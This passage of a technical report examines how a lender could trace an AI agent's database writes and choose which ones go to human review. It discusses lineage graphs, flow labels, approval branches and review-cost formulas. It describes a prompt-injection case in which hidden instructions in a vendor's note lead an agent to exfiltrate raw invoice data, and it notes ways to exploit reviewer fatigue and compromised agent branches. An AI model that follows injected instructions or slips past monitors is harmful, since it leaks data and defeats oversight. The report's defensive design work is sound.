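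The good results therefore required an expert to work on the scripts first. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the method scales. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably need less help.

The method also requires processing a lot of text. An average benchmark script has about 2,000 tokens and 34 output columns, so a model that rereads the script for each column processes about 68,000 tokens. With the open models, the researchers avoided most of this repetition by storing the processed script and reusing it. A lender would run the analysis once per script and again whenever the script changed, which takes far less processing than asking a model about each of the agent's writes.

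It would make sense for the lender to parse its SQL and use a model for the Python script. It should mark the model's edges as inferred, because a model can produce a plausible edge from a source that the script never reads. It could then check the important edges with DataTrace's method, by altering the income column in a test copy and seeing whether the score changes.

### From one edge to a whole path

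A trace fails if any edge on the path is missing. If every edge has the same recall *r*, and misses are independent of one another, the chance that the graph contains all *k* edges of a path is

*r* × *r* × … × *r* = *r*ᵏ

With DataTrace's recall of 94.4% per edge, the graph would contain about 75% of five-edge paths in full (0.944⁵). When join and group keys are included, recall is 76%, and the graph would contain only about 26% of these paths in full. Capturing 99% of them would require a recall of 99.8% per edge.

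A write may also have more than one path to the same record. If two separate five-edge paths lead from the income to the letter, and each has a 75% chance of being complete, the chance that at least one is complete is about 94%. One complete path is enough for the tracker to flag the write, though it might show the reviewer only that path.

In practice, misses probably aren't independent, because a parser tends to fail in the same way on jobs that one team wrote in one style. If all five edges came from such a team, the graph might contain either the whole path or none of it, and the share of complete paths would be closer to 94% than to 75%.

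Misses can also cluster where data passes between systems, which is more harmful because a long path has to include at least one such transfer. Suppose recall is 99% inside each system but 50% for transfers between systems. The trace would capture the whole of a path with four internal edges and one transfer only 48% of the time. Average recall on that path is 89%, and applying that average to all five edges, with independent misses, would give 56%.

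The 75% also doesn't mean that the tracker catches three out of four wrong incomes, because every change to an income follows the same columns through the same jobs. Until someone repairs a missing edge on that path, the tracker misses every wrong income that could lead to a letter. A random check of one write in fifty would at least catch a few of them.

None of these percentages apply to the lender's letter yet. The graph has no complete path to the mailing system until someone records the analyst's spreadsheet, so its recall for that path is zero, no matter how good the parser is.

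### Storing and searching the graph

The size of the graph is not the main obstacle to tracing data across a whole organisation. An edge needs little more than two 8-byte identifiers, so a billion edges take up about 16 GB, which fits in one server's memory. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes a graph at Meta that holds billions of compressed edges in memory and covers web, warehouse and AI systems.

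The lender's graph would be tiny in comparison. If the lender has 1,000 tables of 30 columns each, with three edges per column, the graph would have 90,000 edges and take up less than 2 MB. The agent's own log would be larger, because 400,000 context edges a day add up to 146 million a year, or about 2.3 GB.

Searching a database of direct links takes a new query for every step. Slack, the workplace messaging company, gives the example of a `messages` table that feeds `messages_derived`, which feeds `daily_summary`. Its lineage service used to need one query to find `messages_derived` and another to find `daily_summary`. Slack now runs a job that follows all the connections from each item and saves every pair of linked items with the number of steps between them. One query can then find everything downstream of a table or column.

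The table compares what three companies report about their systems.

| System | Granularity | Volume | How fresh it is | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tables and columns in the warehouse, other assets elsewhere | Billions of edges | Collects some signals as requests run | Measured, but its post gives no figure |
| Slack | Columns | No figure given | Updates its searchable table daily | Asserted for "almost every table" |
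| Databricks | Columns | Depends on the customer | Near real time | Documents known gaps |

Meta's lineage system may not aim to capture every column-level edge. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes completeness below the level of a dataset as explicitly outside the scope of the Unified Lineage System, which Jacques-Silva, Kalyvianaki and colleagues (2025) presented in *Unified Lineage System*. Meta does collect column-level edges, so the lender could expect a similar system to find many of them, but not to guarantee that none are missing.

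Oversight needs a more up-to-date graph than the uses these companies had in mind. Slack built its service partly to find personal data and partly to work out which tables to rebuild after fixing a bug, and a day's delay does little harm to either. But if an engineer starts a new job on Monday morning and the graph updates overnight, a tracker that holds back agent writes will let through writes that the new job will use until the graph updates. Parsing each job's code before its first run would close that gap.

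Slack also records lineage only after a job succeeds, so that failures and retries don't flood the service. A job that changed half its rows and then crashed might leave no edge in the graph, even though the changes remained. Slack finds dashboards by checking which ones fetched data in the past 24 hours, so one that managers open once a quarter wouldn't appear until somebody opened it.

Organisations may also need to keep old edges of the graph. Databricks' *View data lineage using Unity Catalog* says the company's data catalogue keeps lineage for one year. If a customer borrows too much because her income was recorded incorrectly, and misses her first payment 14 months later, the lender will need its own copy of the graph to find out what happened.

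Most of the expense is people's time. Meta spent several years on its inventory and labels before it could build lineage. It also neglected search tools at first, so engineers had to work through raw lineage signals, and the complexity overwhelmed them. The lender has far fewer systems but must do the same jobs in the same order.

### Find what the graph leaves out

Commercial catalogues save much of this work, but they miss some of what agents do. The blog post *instrumenting lineage from scratch with unity catalog* (2026), by an engineer who uses the Databricks product, warns that three common SQL commands create no lineage edges in Unity Catalog: UPDATE, DELETE, and INSERT with typed-in values. MERGE, which updates existing rows and adds new ones, creates edges only if someone turns on a setting.

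An agent changes records with these same commands. The missing edge for the agent's own write does little harm, because the lender's runtime log already records where the value came from. Missing edges for downstream jobs are a bigger worry. If the nightly job uses UPDATE to change credit limits in place, instead of writing a new table, the catalogue may contain no link between incomes and limits. The graph would show no sign of the gap, and every income change would pass without human review.

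Databricks' *data lineage* page lists further limits for user-defined functions. The catalogue records that a function was used between two tables but doesn't link the function to columns. It also doesn't record functions written in SQL when they're used in INSERT, UPDATE or MERGE commands. A lender that keeps its credit-limit formula in a user-defined function should test whether the catalogue shows the path.

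A second catalogue may not provide an independent check, because it may share a source with the first. Collibra's *Databricks Unity Catalog* explains that its product takes column lineage from Databricks' lineage table, so an edge missing from that table would be missing from Collibra too. Dataedo's *databricks unity catalog data lineage* states that Databricks' limits also apply to its product, and that Dataedo creates column lineage for external tables only if Databricks detected the column names automatically and nobody has changed them since.

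Databricks offers a way to add systems outside its platform to the graph, but the feature is still in public preview, and someone has to know that the outside system exists and register it. Slack sometimes adds edges by hand for jobs that don't use SQL, but warns that this scales badly and can make people trust the graph less.

None of these companies publishes the share of real data flows that its graph contains. That share is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of flows to compare the graph with. Slack can say it covers almost every table in its warehouse because it has a list of tables, but the warehouse is only part of the company. The lender's warehouse would also be only part of the company, and its riskiest path runs through a laptop.

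A lender can still estimate coverage by looking for database reads that are missing from the graph. The database logs every account that reads the customer table. Suppose 60 accounts read it in a month, and 52 of them belong to jobs or dashboards already in the graph. The lender can then investigate the other eight, which should include the account used for the analyst's Friday export. The lender can do the same with files that arrive at the mailing system and with payments or reports that leave the company. These checks won't catch someone who copies figures from a screen or forwards the spreadsheet to a colleague.

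Until the lender has explained those eight accounts, the cautious verdict for any write they might read is "unknown". A single export can make this unworkable. The analyst's query reads every customer's contact details, so if the tracker has no record of where the file goes, it has to return "unknown" for every change to those details. Those changes make up most of the agent's 10,000 daily writes. Asking the analyst what she does with the spreadsheet would take a few minutes and settle thousands of verdicts a day.

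## Handle systems that hold both trivial and consequential data

Once the analyst explains her spreadsheet, the lender can complete its graph, but the customer table still feeds a staff dashboard, a credit limit and a final demand. The table is therefore a dual-purpose system, meaning that it has both routine and consequential uses. The term describes how people use data and can apply to a whole store or a single field. It isn't an established technical or legal category, and it is unrelated to the "dual-use" goods that governments put under export controls.

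Many shared stores fit the description.

| Store | Routine use | Consequential use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Staff look up a phone number | A job calculates a credit limit |
| Ticket queue | A team plans its week | A ticket marked "approved" releases a refund |
| Wiki or chat channel | Colleagues share tips | An engineer follows posted instructions during an outage |
| Shared agent memory | An agent recalls that a customer prefers evening calls | Another agent treats a saved note as proof of income |
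| Configuration repository | A developer rewords a button | A changed value turns off a fraud check |

Medical records are another case. According to *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians now communicate with each other mainly through the electronic record, and since April 2021 US clinicians have had to offer patients access to their notes. A remark meant for a colleague may therefore influence treatment, and the patient may read it.

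### From 10,000 flagged writes to 40

Table-level lineage flags every write to a table that has even one serious use. The invented figures below illustrate how much finer tracing could shorten the lender's queue. They cover only writes that might affect a credit limit and assume two minutes of review for each.

| Test | What it rules out | Writes flagged per day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-level lineage | Nothing, because the nightly job reads the table | 10,000 | About 333 hours |
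| Column-level lineage | Fields the job never uses, such as postal address | 1,500 | 50 hours |
| Row-level lineage | Customers who have no credit limit | 300 | 10 hours |
| What-if test | Writes that leave every limit unchanged | 40 | 80 minutes |

The 1,500 writes include the 200 to fields that supply a value to the credit limit. The rest change fields such as account status, which the job uses to filter and join rows. Row-level lineage removes 1,200 writes because many of the lender's customers have a fixed loan and no credit limit. The what-if test removes cases such as a raise for a customer already at the $20,000 cap.

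A single missing dependency can make the last figure badly misleading. Suppose the agent changes 60 postal addresses a day for customers who are behind on payments, and the collection letters take their addresses from the analyst's unrecorded spreadsheet. If an address is wrong, a final demand goes to the customer's former home. Table-level lineage would have flagged all 60 changes, but only because it flags everything. The three narrower tests flag none of them, so reviewers see only 40 of the 100 consequential writes.

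Their queue still takes 80 minutes, and nothing in it suggests a problem. If the lender records the missing edge, the queue grows to 100 writes and takes 200 minutes, so a manager who judged the tracker by how much review work it creates would prefer the faulty version.

### Loops that connect everything

Finer lineage shortens the queue only if some writes have no path to a consequential record, and feedback loops can leave very few such writes. Suppose the nightly job lowers the credit limits of customers whom staff have repeatedly failed to reach. A wrong phone number leads to failed calls, which the agent records and the job reads, so the phone number now has a path to the credit limit. If the service team also calls customers with high limits first, the credit limit and the call records affect each other in a loop. Data in each table in the loop can affect all the others, so one consequential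 record is enough to flag writes to every table in it.

This doesn't take many edges. If each of the lender's 1,000 tables fed three others chosen at random, the share *s* of tables that a typical write could reach would satisfy

*s* = 1 − e^(−3*s*)

which gives about 0.94, or 940 tables. Real databases are more orderly, since data mostly flows from raw records to reports. But whenever staff or agents act on a report and record what they did, some data returns to the start. Meta (2025) published a diagram of the datasets affected by one privacy rule in its warehouse, which shows a dense web of dependencies. It doesn't report how many datasets a typical one can reach, so the diagram is only weak evidence of how common such loops are.

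The lender could shorten its traces by stopping each one at the next agent write. The record of a failed call is an agent write, so the tracker will assess it separately when the agent writes it. But the call did fail, so a reviewer will probably approve the record unless the screen also shows that the agent changed the phone number the week before.

### Uses that appear only when someone reads the data

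An agent may save a note that a customer starts a new job in March, so that the next person to speak to her can ask how it is going. In May, a loan officer might treat the same note as evidence of income. No tracker could have predicted in March which use would follow. Shared agent memory makes later uses even harder to predict, because a model may retrieve any note that resembles its current task. The lender can't trace data to a use that doesn't exist yet, but it can review old writes when a new use appears.

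Engineers at Meta faced the same difficulty with privacy rules. Meta (2024) gives the example of "banana data", which the company may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. When a web request loads this data, the system flags the request because the caller's intent is unknown. An engineer then has to label the request as well, because the data's label only limits how people may use it, and the actual purpose depends on the caller.

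When a person reads a record and acts on it, the provenance graph may not capture the link. Suppose the agent writes "customer was evasive about her job" in a call summary. A loan officer reads the summary and refuses an application that he might otherwise have approved. No program copied anything from the summary to the decision, so the graph has no edge between them. A log of page views would show that he opened the summary, but not whether it changed his mind.

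Research on medical notes suggests that wording alone can affect how readers see a patient. *Words Matter*, a study of language in mental health records, describes earlier experiments in which clinicians who read invented case descriptions with stigmatizing language were more likely to have negative attitudes toward the patient. These experiments measured clinicians' attitudes, not lenders' decisions, but they are still a good reason not to treat free-text notes as harmless just because no job reads them.

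### Labels that spread until they mean nothing

The lender could label the data instead of tracing each write. This is the idea behind information-flow control, the security method that FIDES and CaMeL use. The lender would mark every new agent write as "unreviewed", and anything calculated from it would get the same label. A credit limit with that label would need a person's approval before it took effect.

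The trouble is that one labelled input is enough to label the whole result. If a share *p* of rows is unreviewed, at random, and a result depends on *n* rows, the chance that the result has no label is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one row in 1,000 is unreviewed, a limit based on two customers has a 99.8% chance of staying unlabelled, but the average income of a district with 5,000 customers has only a 0.7% chance. If the lender uses that average to set limits, nearly every limit in the district will be labelled "unreviewed", and the label will no longer help anyone choose what to check.

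*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with the label "everything". It proposes softer labels that measure how much information a result reveals about each labelled input. An average over 5,000 customers would be labelled as revealing very little about any one customer's income. The lender would still have to measure that amount and choose a cut-off, and many small amounts could add up.

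Better system design only delays the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory and colleagues simulated systems with five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Compared with an ideal layout, that share was about five percentage points higher with a central coordinator and about three points higher with a ring of agents. Because no layout stopped the spread, the researchers concluded that such systems also need declassification, an approved way to remove a label.

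Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, show why an agent can't remove one by itself. Their labels have two parts, the set of people *R* who may read the data and a trust level *t*. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Each new piece can therefore tighten the result's label but never loosen it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if the label blocks an action, reading more data will not unblock it. Someone or something outside the model has to approve that exact action, clean the data by a registered method, or resolve a label that was unknown.

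Their software can also avoid the label. It opens a disposable branch of the agent, which reads the risky material and returns only an answer in a fixed form. Across 1,320 guarded test runs, the researchers observed no successful attacks, with utility scores between 64.2% and 91%. But a compromised branch can still return a false value that the form allows, such as a monthly income of $32,000 at the lender.

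### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta's Policy Zones is the largest deployed system of this kind with public details. It enforces purpose limitation, the principle that a company may use data only for the purposes it has stated. Meta began with "point checks", which are conditions in code and access lists on datasets. These required engineers to keep data for different purposes in separate datasets and to re-audit the checks whenever the code changed.

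Meta then added lineage, which showed where protected data went next. Meta says this still wasn't enough, partly because lineage could detect transfers only some time after they happened. Engineers also had to audit a large number of datasets one by one, and the checks gave them little control over what happened to the data further downstream. A lender that relied on lineage alone might not learn that a wrong income had affected a credit limit until an hour later.

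Meta still uses lineage to find where controls should go before it enforces a rule. Once engineers have fully implemented the rule, Policy Zones enforces it alone.

Enforcement starts with a label on the source, such as MESSAGING_DATA. Data derived from that source must have restrictions at least as strict. When a job submits an SQL query, a parser identifies its inputs and outputs, and a policy service checks the labels and the intended purpose. If the flow is allowed, the service issues a signed key, which a second service checks when the job accesses the data. The key lets the second service process a read of table A and a write to table B as one flow, rather than as unrelated requests as it did before this change.

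According to Meta, the system controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. Engineers can label tables, columns or rows. They first run a new rule in a logging mode that records violations without blocking anything, so they can fix the jobs the rule would break.

Labels spread too far at Meta as well. By default, a job that touches protected data even incidentally passes the label to everything it produces. Meta limits this through reclassification, a controlled exception that stops the label where the data is no longer sensitive. Depending on the label, this may require a privacy-preserving transformation or a review by a human expert. Meta first tried more detailed rules that needed no such exceptions, but engineers found blocked flows very hard to understand, so it switched to simple labels and used reclassification for the difficult cases.

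Meta's system took years to integrate, and one complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Checking data flows also used too much computing power until Meta made it ten times more efficient. Code that isn't written in SQL remains a problem, and for some of it Meta has gone back to keeping the data separate.

Policy Zones is good evidence that a company can check data flows as they happen at very large scale, but weaker evidence that such checks would pick the right writes for a person to review. Meta's posts don't report how often the system blocks a harmless flow, or how many labels engineers have to reclassify. Meta's labels are also meant to keep private data from getting out, whereas the lender wants to keep wrong data from getting in. The lender could still use the same mechanism. InfoQ's *Tracking and Controlling Data Flows at Scale in GenAI* reports that Meta's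 controls can log a flow, block it or send it along an approved route, and the lender's approved route could lead to a reviewer.

Labels can also keep the graph manageable. *Towards practical information flow control and audit* (Pasquier, 2016) describes a smaller system that combines flow rules with a provenance graph recording only the flows relevant to those rules. An auditor could query the graph to show, for example, that no personal data had reached a third party without being anonymised. The lender could check whether any agent write had reached a credit limit without being reviewed.

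### Split the store where the uses are separate

A simpler remedy is to store the consequential fields separately. The lender could keep incomes and debts in one table and contact details in another. Even table-level lineage would then not flag an ordinary correction to an email address. The lender could also block its contact-details agent from writing to the financial table.

Splitting works badly when many programs need both kinds of data. The lender would have to rewrite the jobs that use the old table and check that nobody later adds a serious use to the harmless table. Splitting also doesn't help when a single field has two uses. If the lender uses the same phone number to call a customer and to text them login codes, storing it twice would only add a new risk that someone updates one copy and forgets the other.

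### Check data when a consequential job reads it

When the nightly job reads an income, the lender knows what the income is for. Checking it then avoids having to guess its use when the agent writes it. This can also save work, because the agent may change a field three times during the day, but the job reads only the final value.

The Data Flow Control system that Summers and Wu developed can express such a check as a rule on the query. The lender's rule might look like this:

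```
SOURCE Customers SINK CreditLimits
CONSTRAINT min(Customers.reviewed) = 1
ON FAIL hold_for_review
```

The first line applies the rule whenever a query uses customer records to write credit limits. The second requires every customer row used to calculate a limit to have the value 1 in a `reviewed` column, where 0 means a change is waiting for a person to review it. Account A has two holders, so the check fails if either holder's income is unreviewed. The last line names a function that the lender must write. The built-in options would remove the result or cancel the query, and either could leave customers without an updated limit.

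Summers and Wu tested their method on five database engines and found almost no slowdown. They also asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether queries broke very simple rules. Ang and colleagues report that the models took up to 2.2 seconds and reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.4. Newer models would probably do better, but the test gave the models only the query and its first 100 results, which isn't enough to reliably judge a total that includes more rows.

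If the job runs at night, when nobody is there to review, the lender needs a safe default. It could use the last reviewed income, which for customer 48213 is $2,900, and keep account A's limit at $11,400 until morning. But if a customer has just lost her job, her previous income would give her too much credit. For this decision, the lender could use whichever income is lower.

An approval may also no longer apply when the job runs. In *Beyond Data Lineage*, Lee (2026) describes an agent that merges two records of the same supplier. A member of staff approves a change to the address and contact details. Before the agent acts, someone puts a fraud hold on the supplier, and the agent's write now also changes a banking field. The lineage is complete, yet the database should refuse the write. Lee argues that the receiving system should check each change at the last moment when it can still stop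 it. This is a practitioner's opinion without test results, but the example shows why an approval should cover specific values rather than a general task. At the lender, any later change to an income should set `reviewed` back to 0.

The rule covers only queries that pass through it, and Summers and Wu's method doesn't yet handle negation or recursion. The analyst's export could leave out the `reviewed` column, so the debt-collection team wouldn't know which details were waiting for review. Ang and colleagues argue that a rule should apply to information wherever it moves, through SQL, Python, files and prompts alike, but this remains a research goal. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the method to an agent's proposed actions, and can report to the agent which rule it broke so it can try again. It covers only flows visible to the software that runs the agent, so it wouldn't cover a spreadsheet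 on the analyst's laptop.

### Require approval before serious use

A promotion step keeps new data in a provisional area until it passes a check. The nightly job would read only approved data, so an agent's mistake would not affect credit limits even if the tracker had failed to record that the data feeds into them.

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for large analytical databases. Agents work on a branch, which behaves like a separate copy of the data, and a person approves the merge into the live version. A new branch is only a pointer to existing files, so it copies nothing until an agent makes a change. The merge publishes all the changed tables together, so a job that fails halfway cannot leave one new table beside two old ones.

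GitLake runs on the commercial platform Bauplan, where 95% of new branches take about 80 milliseconds or less to create. About ten merges in 100,000 run into conflicts, because code generates the tables and conflicts arise only when two people or agents change that code at once. A lender whose agents edit customer rows directly shouldn't expect such a low rate. When Sheng and colleagues modelled the design, they also found that an agent can start a new branch from the remains of a failed job and later merge the inconsistent data into the live version.

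Ordinary databases may struggle with branches. Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL on tasks in which agents create many short-lived branches, and none of the databases completed the benchmark. In the systems designed for quick branching, reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower. The lender, which doesn't need thousands of branches, could get much of the benefit by storing two incomes for each customer, the latest and the last approved, and letting the nightly job read only the approved one.

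Two versions of the same data can confuse people. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) reports that Bauplan's users created more than a million branches in one quarter, so several versions of the same table are now likely to exist at once. Business users often don't know which one answers their question. At the lender, a customer might hear that her new income is on file while her limit still depends on the old one, so the service team's screen should show both figures.

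Approval also takes time. Sheng and colleagues warn that if people must review every merge, checking will become the new bottleneck. Column-level lineage flags 1,500 writes a day, and the lender would need 50 hours to approve them all manually. Software could approve the writes that pass the what-if test and leave the other 40 to people, but then a missing dependency could let a wrong value through again. The lender might allow automatic approval only for uses it has mapped well, such as the nightly job, and require a person to approve any data before it goes into a collection letter.

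Several language editions of Wikipedia, a store that people read directly, use FlaggedRevs, which hides edits by new or anonymous users until a trusted editor approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 editions and found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits from public view. The system may have discouraged some people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. The wait wouldn't discourage an AI agent, but an agent could fill the review queue much faster than volunteers do.

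The same arrangement would help with the agent's remark that a customer was evasive. No lineage graph can trace how that remark affects a loan officer's judgement, but the lender can control whether he sees it before someone has checked it against the call transcript. His screen could show only approved notes by default, with the rest behind a button that logs who presses it.

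## Set the rule that sends an action to a person

On an ordinary day, the lender's tracker finds 40 agent writes that change a credit limit. Most are correct, and checking a correct write takes a reviewer two minutes and prevents no errors. Thousands of other writes have a small or unknown chance of mattering. The lender needs a rule for choosing which writes a person should see, and software that enforces the rule before the nightly job runs.

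### Compare the expected gain with the cost

Suppose the lender lets a write through unchecked. Let *e* be the chance that the write is wrong, *i* the chance that a wrong write influences a consequential record, and *L* the loss if it does. The lender expects to lose *e* × *i* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of errors cuts this to *e* × *i* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the review costs *c* in staff time and the wait costs *w*. A review is worthwhile when

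*e* × *i* × *L* × *d* > *c* + *w*

Suppose 2% of the agent's income changes are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and a review costs $2. Suppose also that a harmful error causes a $2,000 loss, a little under a quarter of the $8,600 in extra credit that account A received. If the what-if test shows that the write changes a limit, the probability of influence is 1. A review then saves 0.02 × 1 × $2,000 × 0.7 = $28 on average. The delay adds no cost here because the job doesn't run until night.

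By contrast, a loan officer might or might not read a call summary. If 3% of wrong summaries change a loan decision, reviewing a summary saves $0.84 but costs $2. Both writes can reach a lending decision, so a tracker that checked only for that would flag both. With these figures, a review pays for itself when the chance that an error changes the loan decision is above about 7%.

That chance can change after the agent writes the note. It might rise to 30% when a customer applies for a loan and an officer is about to open her file. The expected gain is then $8.40, so it makes sense to review the note at that point rather than on the day of the call.

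Reviewers also reject some correct writes. If they reject 5% of them and each mistake costs $10 to sort out, the average review costs another $0.49. That hardly matters for incomes, but it would cancel more than half the gain from reviewing a call note.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule, in which an agent hands a task to a person if its chance of being right is below

1 − *c* / *L*

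For the lender, the threshold is 99.9%, so an agent that is right 98% of the time should escalate everything. The formula assumes that every error does harm and that escalation always prevents it. If we allow for influence and missed errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c* / (*i* × *L* × *d*), which is 99.86% for the income and 95.2% for the call note. The same agent would then escalate the income but not the call note.

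The paper also proves that its threshold minimizes cost only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and that a consistent bias in them raises it. If the agent reports 99.9% confidence in the incomes it writes but is right only 98% of the time, the lender would let them all through without review and give up $26 per write. It's safer to measure the error rate than to rely on the agent's reported confidence.

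### Add a fixed list and a limit on reviewers' hours

The formula protects poorly against rare disasters, because nobody can estimate tiny probabilities well. Suppose the agent can send a $5,000 refund to a foreign account, and the lender believes that one in 2,000 such refunds goes to the wrong place. A review would save $1.75 on average, so the refund goes through unchecked. If the true rate is one in 500, a review would save $7. A lender that sends 300 such refunds a year couldn't tell those rates apart for years.

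*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) doesn't rely on such estimates alone. Under its rule, an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost is above a spending limit. The lender can start such a list with the records that scored 3 for irreversibility or size of harm. The figures below are invented, and the last column combines the formula with that list.

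| Agent write | Chance of error | Chance of influence | Loss | Expected gain from review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income that changes a credit limit | 2% | 100% | $2,000 | $28.00 | Review |
| Address to which a final demand is about to go | 2% | 100% | $300 | $4.20 | Review |
| Call note, no loan application pending | 2% | 3% | $2,000 | $0.84 | Let through |
| Phone number used only for calls | 2% | 100% | $10 | $0.14 | Let through |
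| Refund to a foreign account | 0.05% | 100% | $5,000 | $1.75 | Review, because it's on the list |

The formula also treats each review as if it were the only one that day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every error for a set number of reviews, then the share caught falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, the reviewer catches 70% of errors at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th.

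In that model, an unnecessary review costs much more than $2. Suppose one person checks the lender's 40 credit-limit writes and also has to review a harmless note at the start of the day. The reviewer is then slightly more tired for 16 of the 40 writes. Accuracy on each of those drops by two points, worth $0.80, so reviewing the note costs $12.80 in missed errors.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. When the simulated reviewer began to tire after 25 reviews, the safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows how review could backfire but not how many reviews a person can do well. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones.

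Even an accurate tracker can fill the review queue with harmless actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. At the lender, that rate would add about 100 harmless writes a day to the 40 that matter.

The lender should therefore rank flagged writes by expected gain and have people review them from the top. It also needs a plan for days when reviewers run out of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer and risk level. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Raising the threshold instead would be easier but would let through writes that the lender had already decided were worth checking.

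### Zhou's model of when users should check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) study the related question of when an agent should pause during a long task and ask its user to confirm the work so far. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

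Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. If *p*ₖ is the chance that the agent gets step *k* right, the chance that the first error is at step *m* is

*p*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *p*ₘ₋₁ × (1 − *p*ₘ)

For each possible *m*, the model adds up the time to inspect the steps up to *m*, correct the error, redo the steps from *m* to *j*, and finish the task. It weights these totals by their probabilities and adds the time for the check. It then works backward from the last step to find the best checkpoint after each starting point.

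In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, inspection or repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best plan is to check after the second and third, then let the last two run together.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred checkpoints. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. The simulated agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

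The lender couldn't use this model to choose which writes to review, because the model accounts only for time. An error in the last step adds little time, since there is little to redo, but the last step is often the one that sends the letter or the money. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and leave mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work. The model would suit long jobs whose errors can be repaired, such as merging duplicate customer files, where an early mistake spoils everything after it.

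Their method for updating success rates would also help with the lender's formula. The lender could start by assuming 2 errors in 100 income changes. If reviewers check 200 more and find one error, the estimate becomes 3 in 300, or 1%. The true rate will be higher because reviewers miss some errors. Counting errors is still more reliable than intuition. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and needed few checks, but agents often failed at it.

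### When the tracker doesn't know

The formula needs a value for *i*, and a tracker with incomplete records can't supply one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's lineage shows that it contains raw invoice data.

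The monitor first checks whether its lineage graph is complete for the proposed action. If it isn't, the monitor returns "unknown" without checking whether the action breaks the user's rule. Missing evidence therefore never counts as proof of safety or of a violation.

On a benchmark that Hossain and colleagues built, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When software blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and it completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The agents worked in a sandbox whose events the monitor could record, but a lender whose data passes through an analyst's laptop would see many more unknowns.

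Blocking every flagged action could stop the business. Before the analyst explained her spreadsheet, that rule would have blocked nearly every change to a customer's contact details. Asking a person to review 9,000 of these changes a day would cost $18,000, and allowing them all would mean ignoring the warning.

The lender can instead estimate the chance of influence for a whole group of unknown writes by tracing a random sample by hand. If 3 out of 100 influence a consequential record, the estimate is 3%, below the 7% at which review is worthwhile. But a sample that small is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 8.5%. Finding 9 out of 300 would bring that upper limit below 6%, which is low enough to let the rest through without review if their errors are easy to repair.

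| Verdict | Lender can repair the harm | Lender can't repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No path to a consequential record | Let through | Let through, with random checks |
| Path found | Apply the formula | A person approves it first |
| Unknown | Apply the formula to a sampled estimate | Block until someone traces the path |

The random checks are necessary because a tracker can return "unknown" only if something shows that its records are incomplete. If an edge is missing and nothing shows the gap, the tracker returns "no path".

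### Data Flow Control

With Data Flow Control, the lender writes its rule once as a policy, and software applies it to every SQL query that moves data between the tables the policy names. If the lender instead wrote the rule into each program that sets credit limits, a new program might leave it out.

The policy judges each row of the query's result by its provenance monomials, which are the separate products in its polynomial. Account A's polynomial, *c*₁·*h*₁ + *c*₂·*h*₂, has two monomials, and the policy treats them as a small table:

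| Monomial | Customer | Monthly income | `reviewed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*₁·*h*₁ | 48213 | $32,000 | 0 |
| *c*₂·*h*₂ | 48214 | $2,800 | 1 |

The policy's constraint has to turn this table into true or false, for example by requiring the lowest value of `reviewed` to be 1. Summers and Wu chose monomials because they stay the same no matter how the database arranges the query.

If *M*(*o*) stands for the monomials behind a result row *o*, *B* for the constraint and *F* for the response to a failure, the query returns

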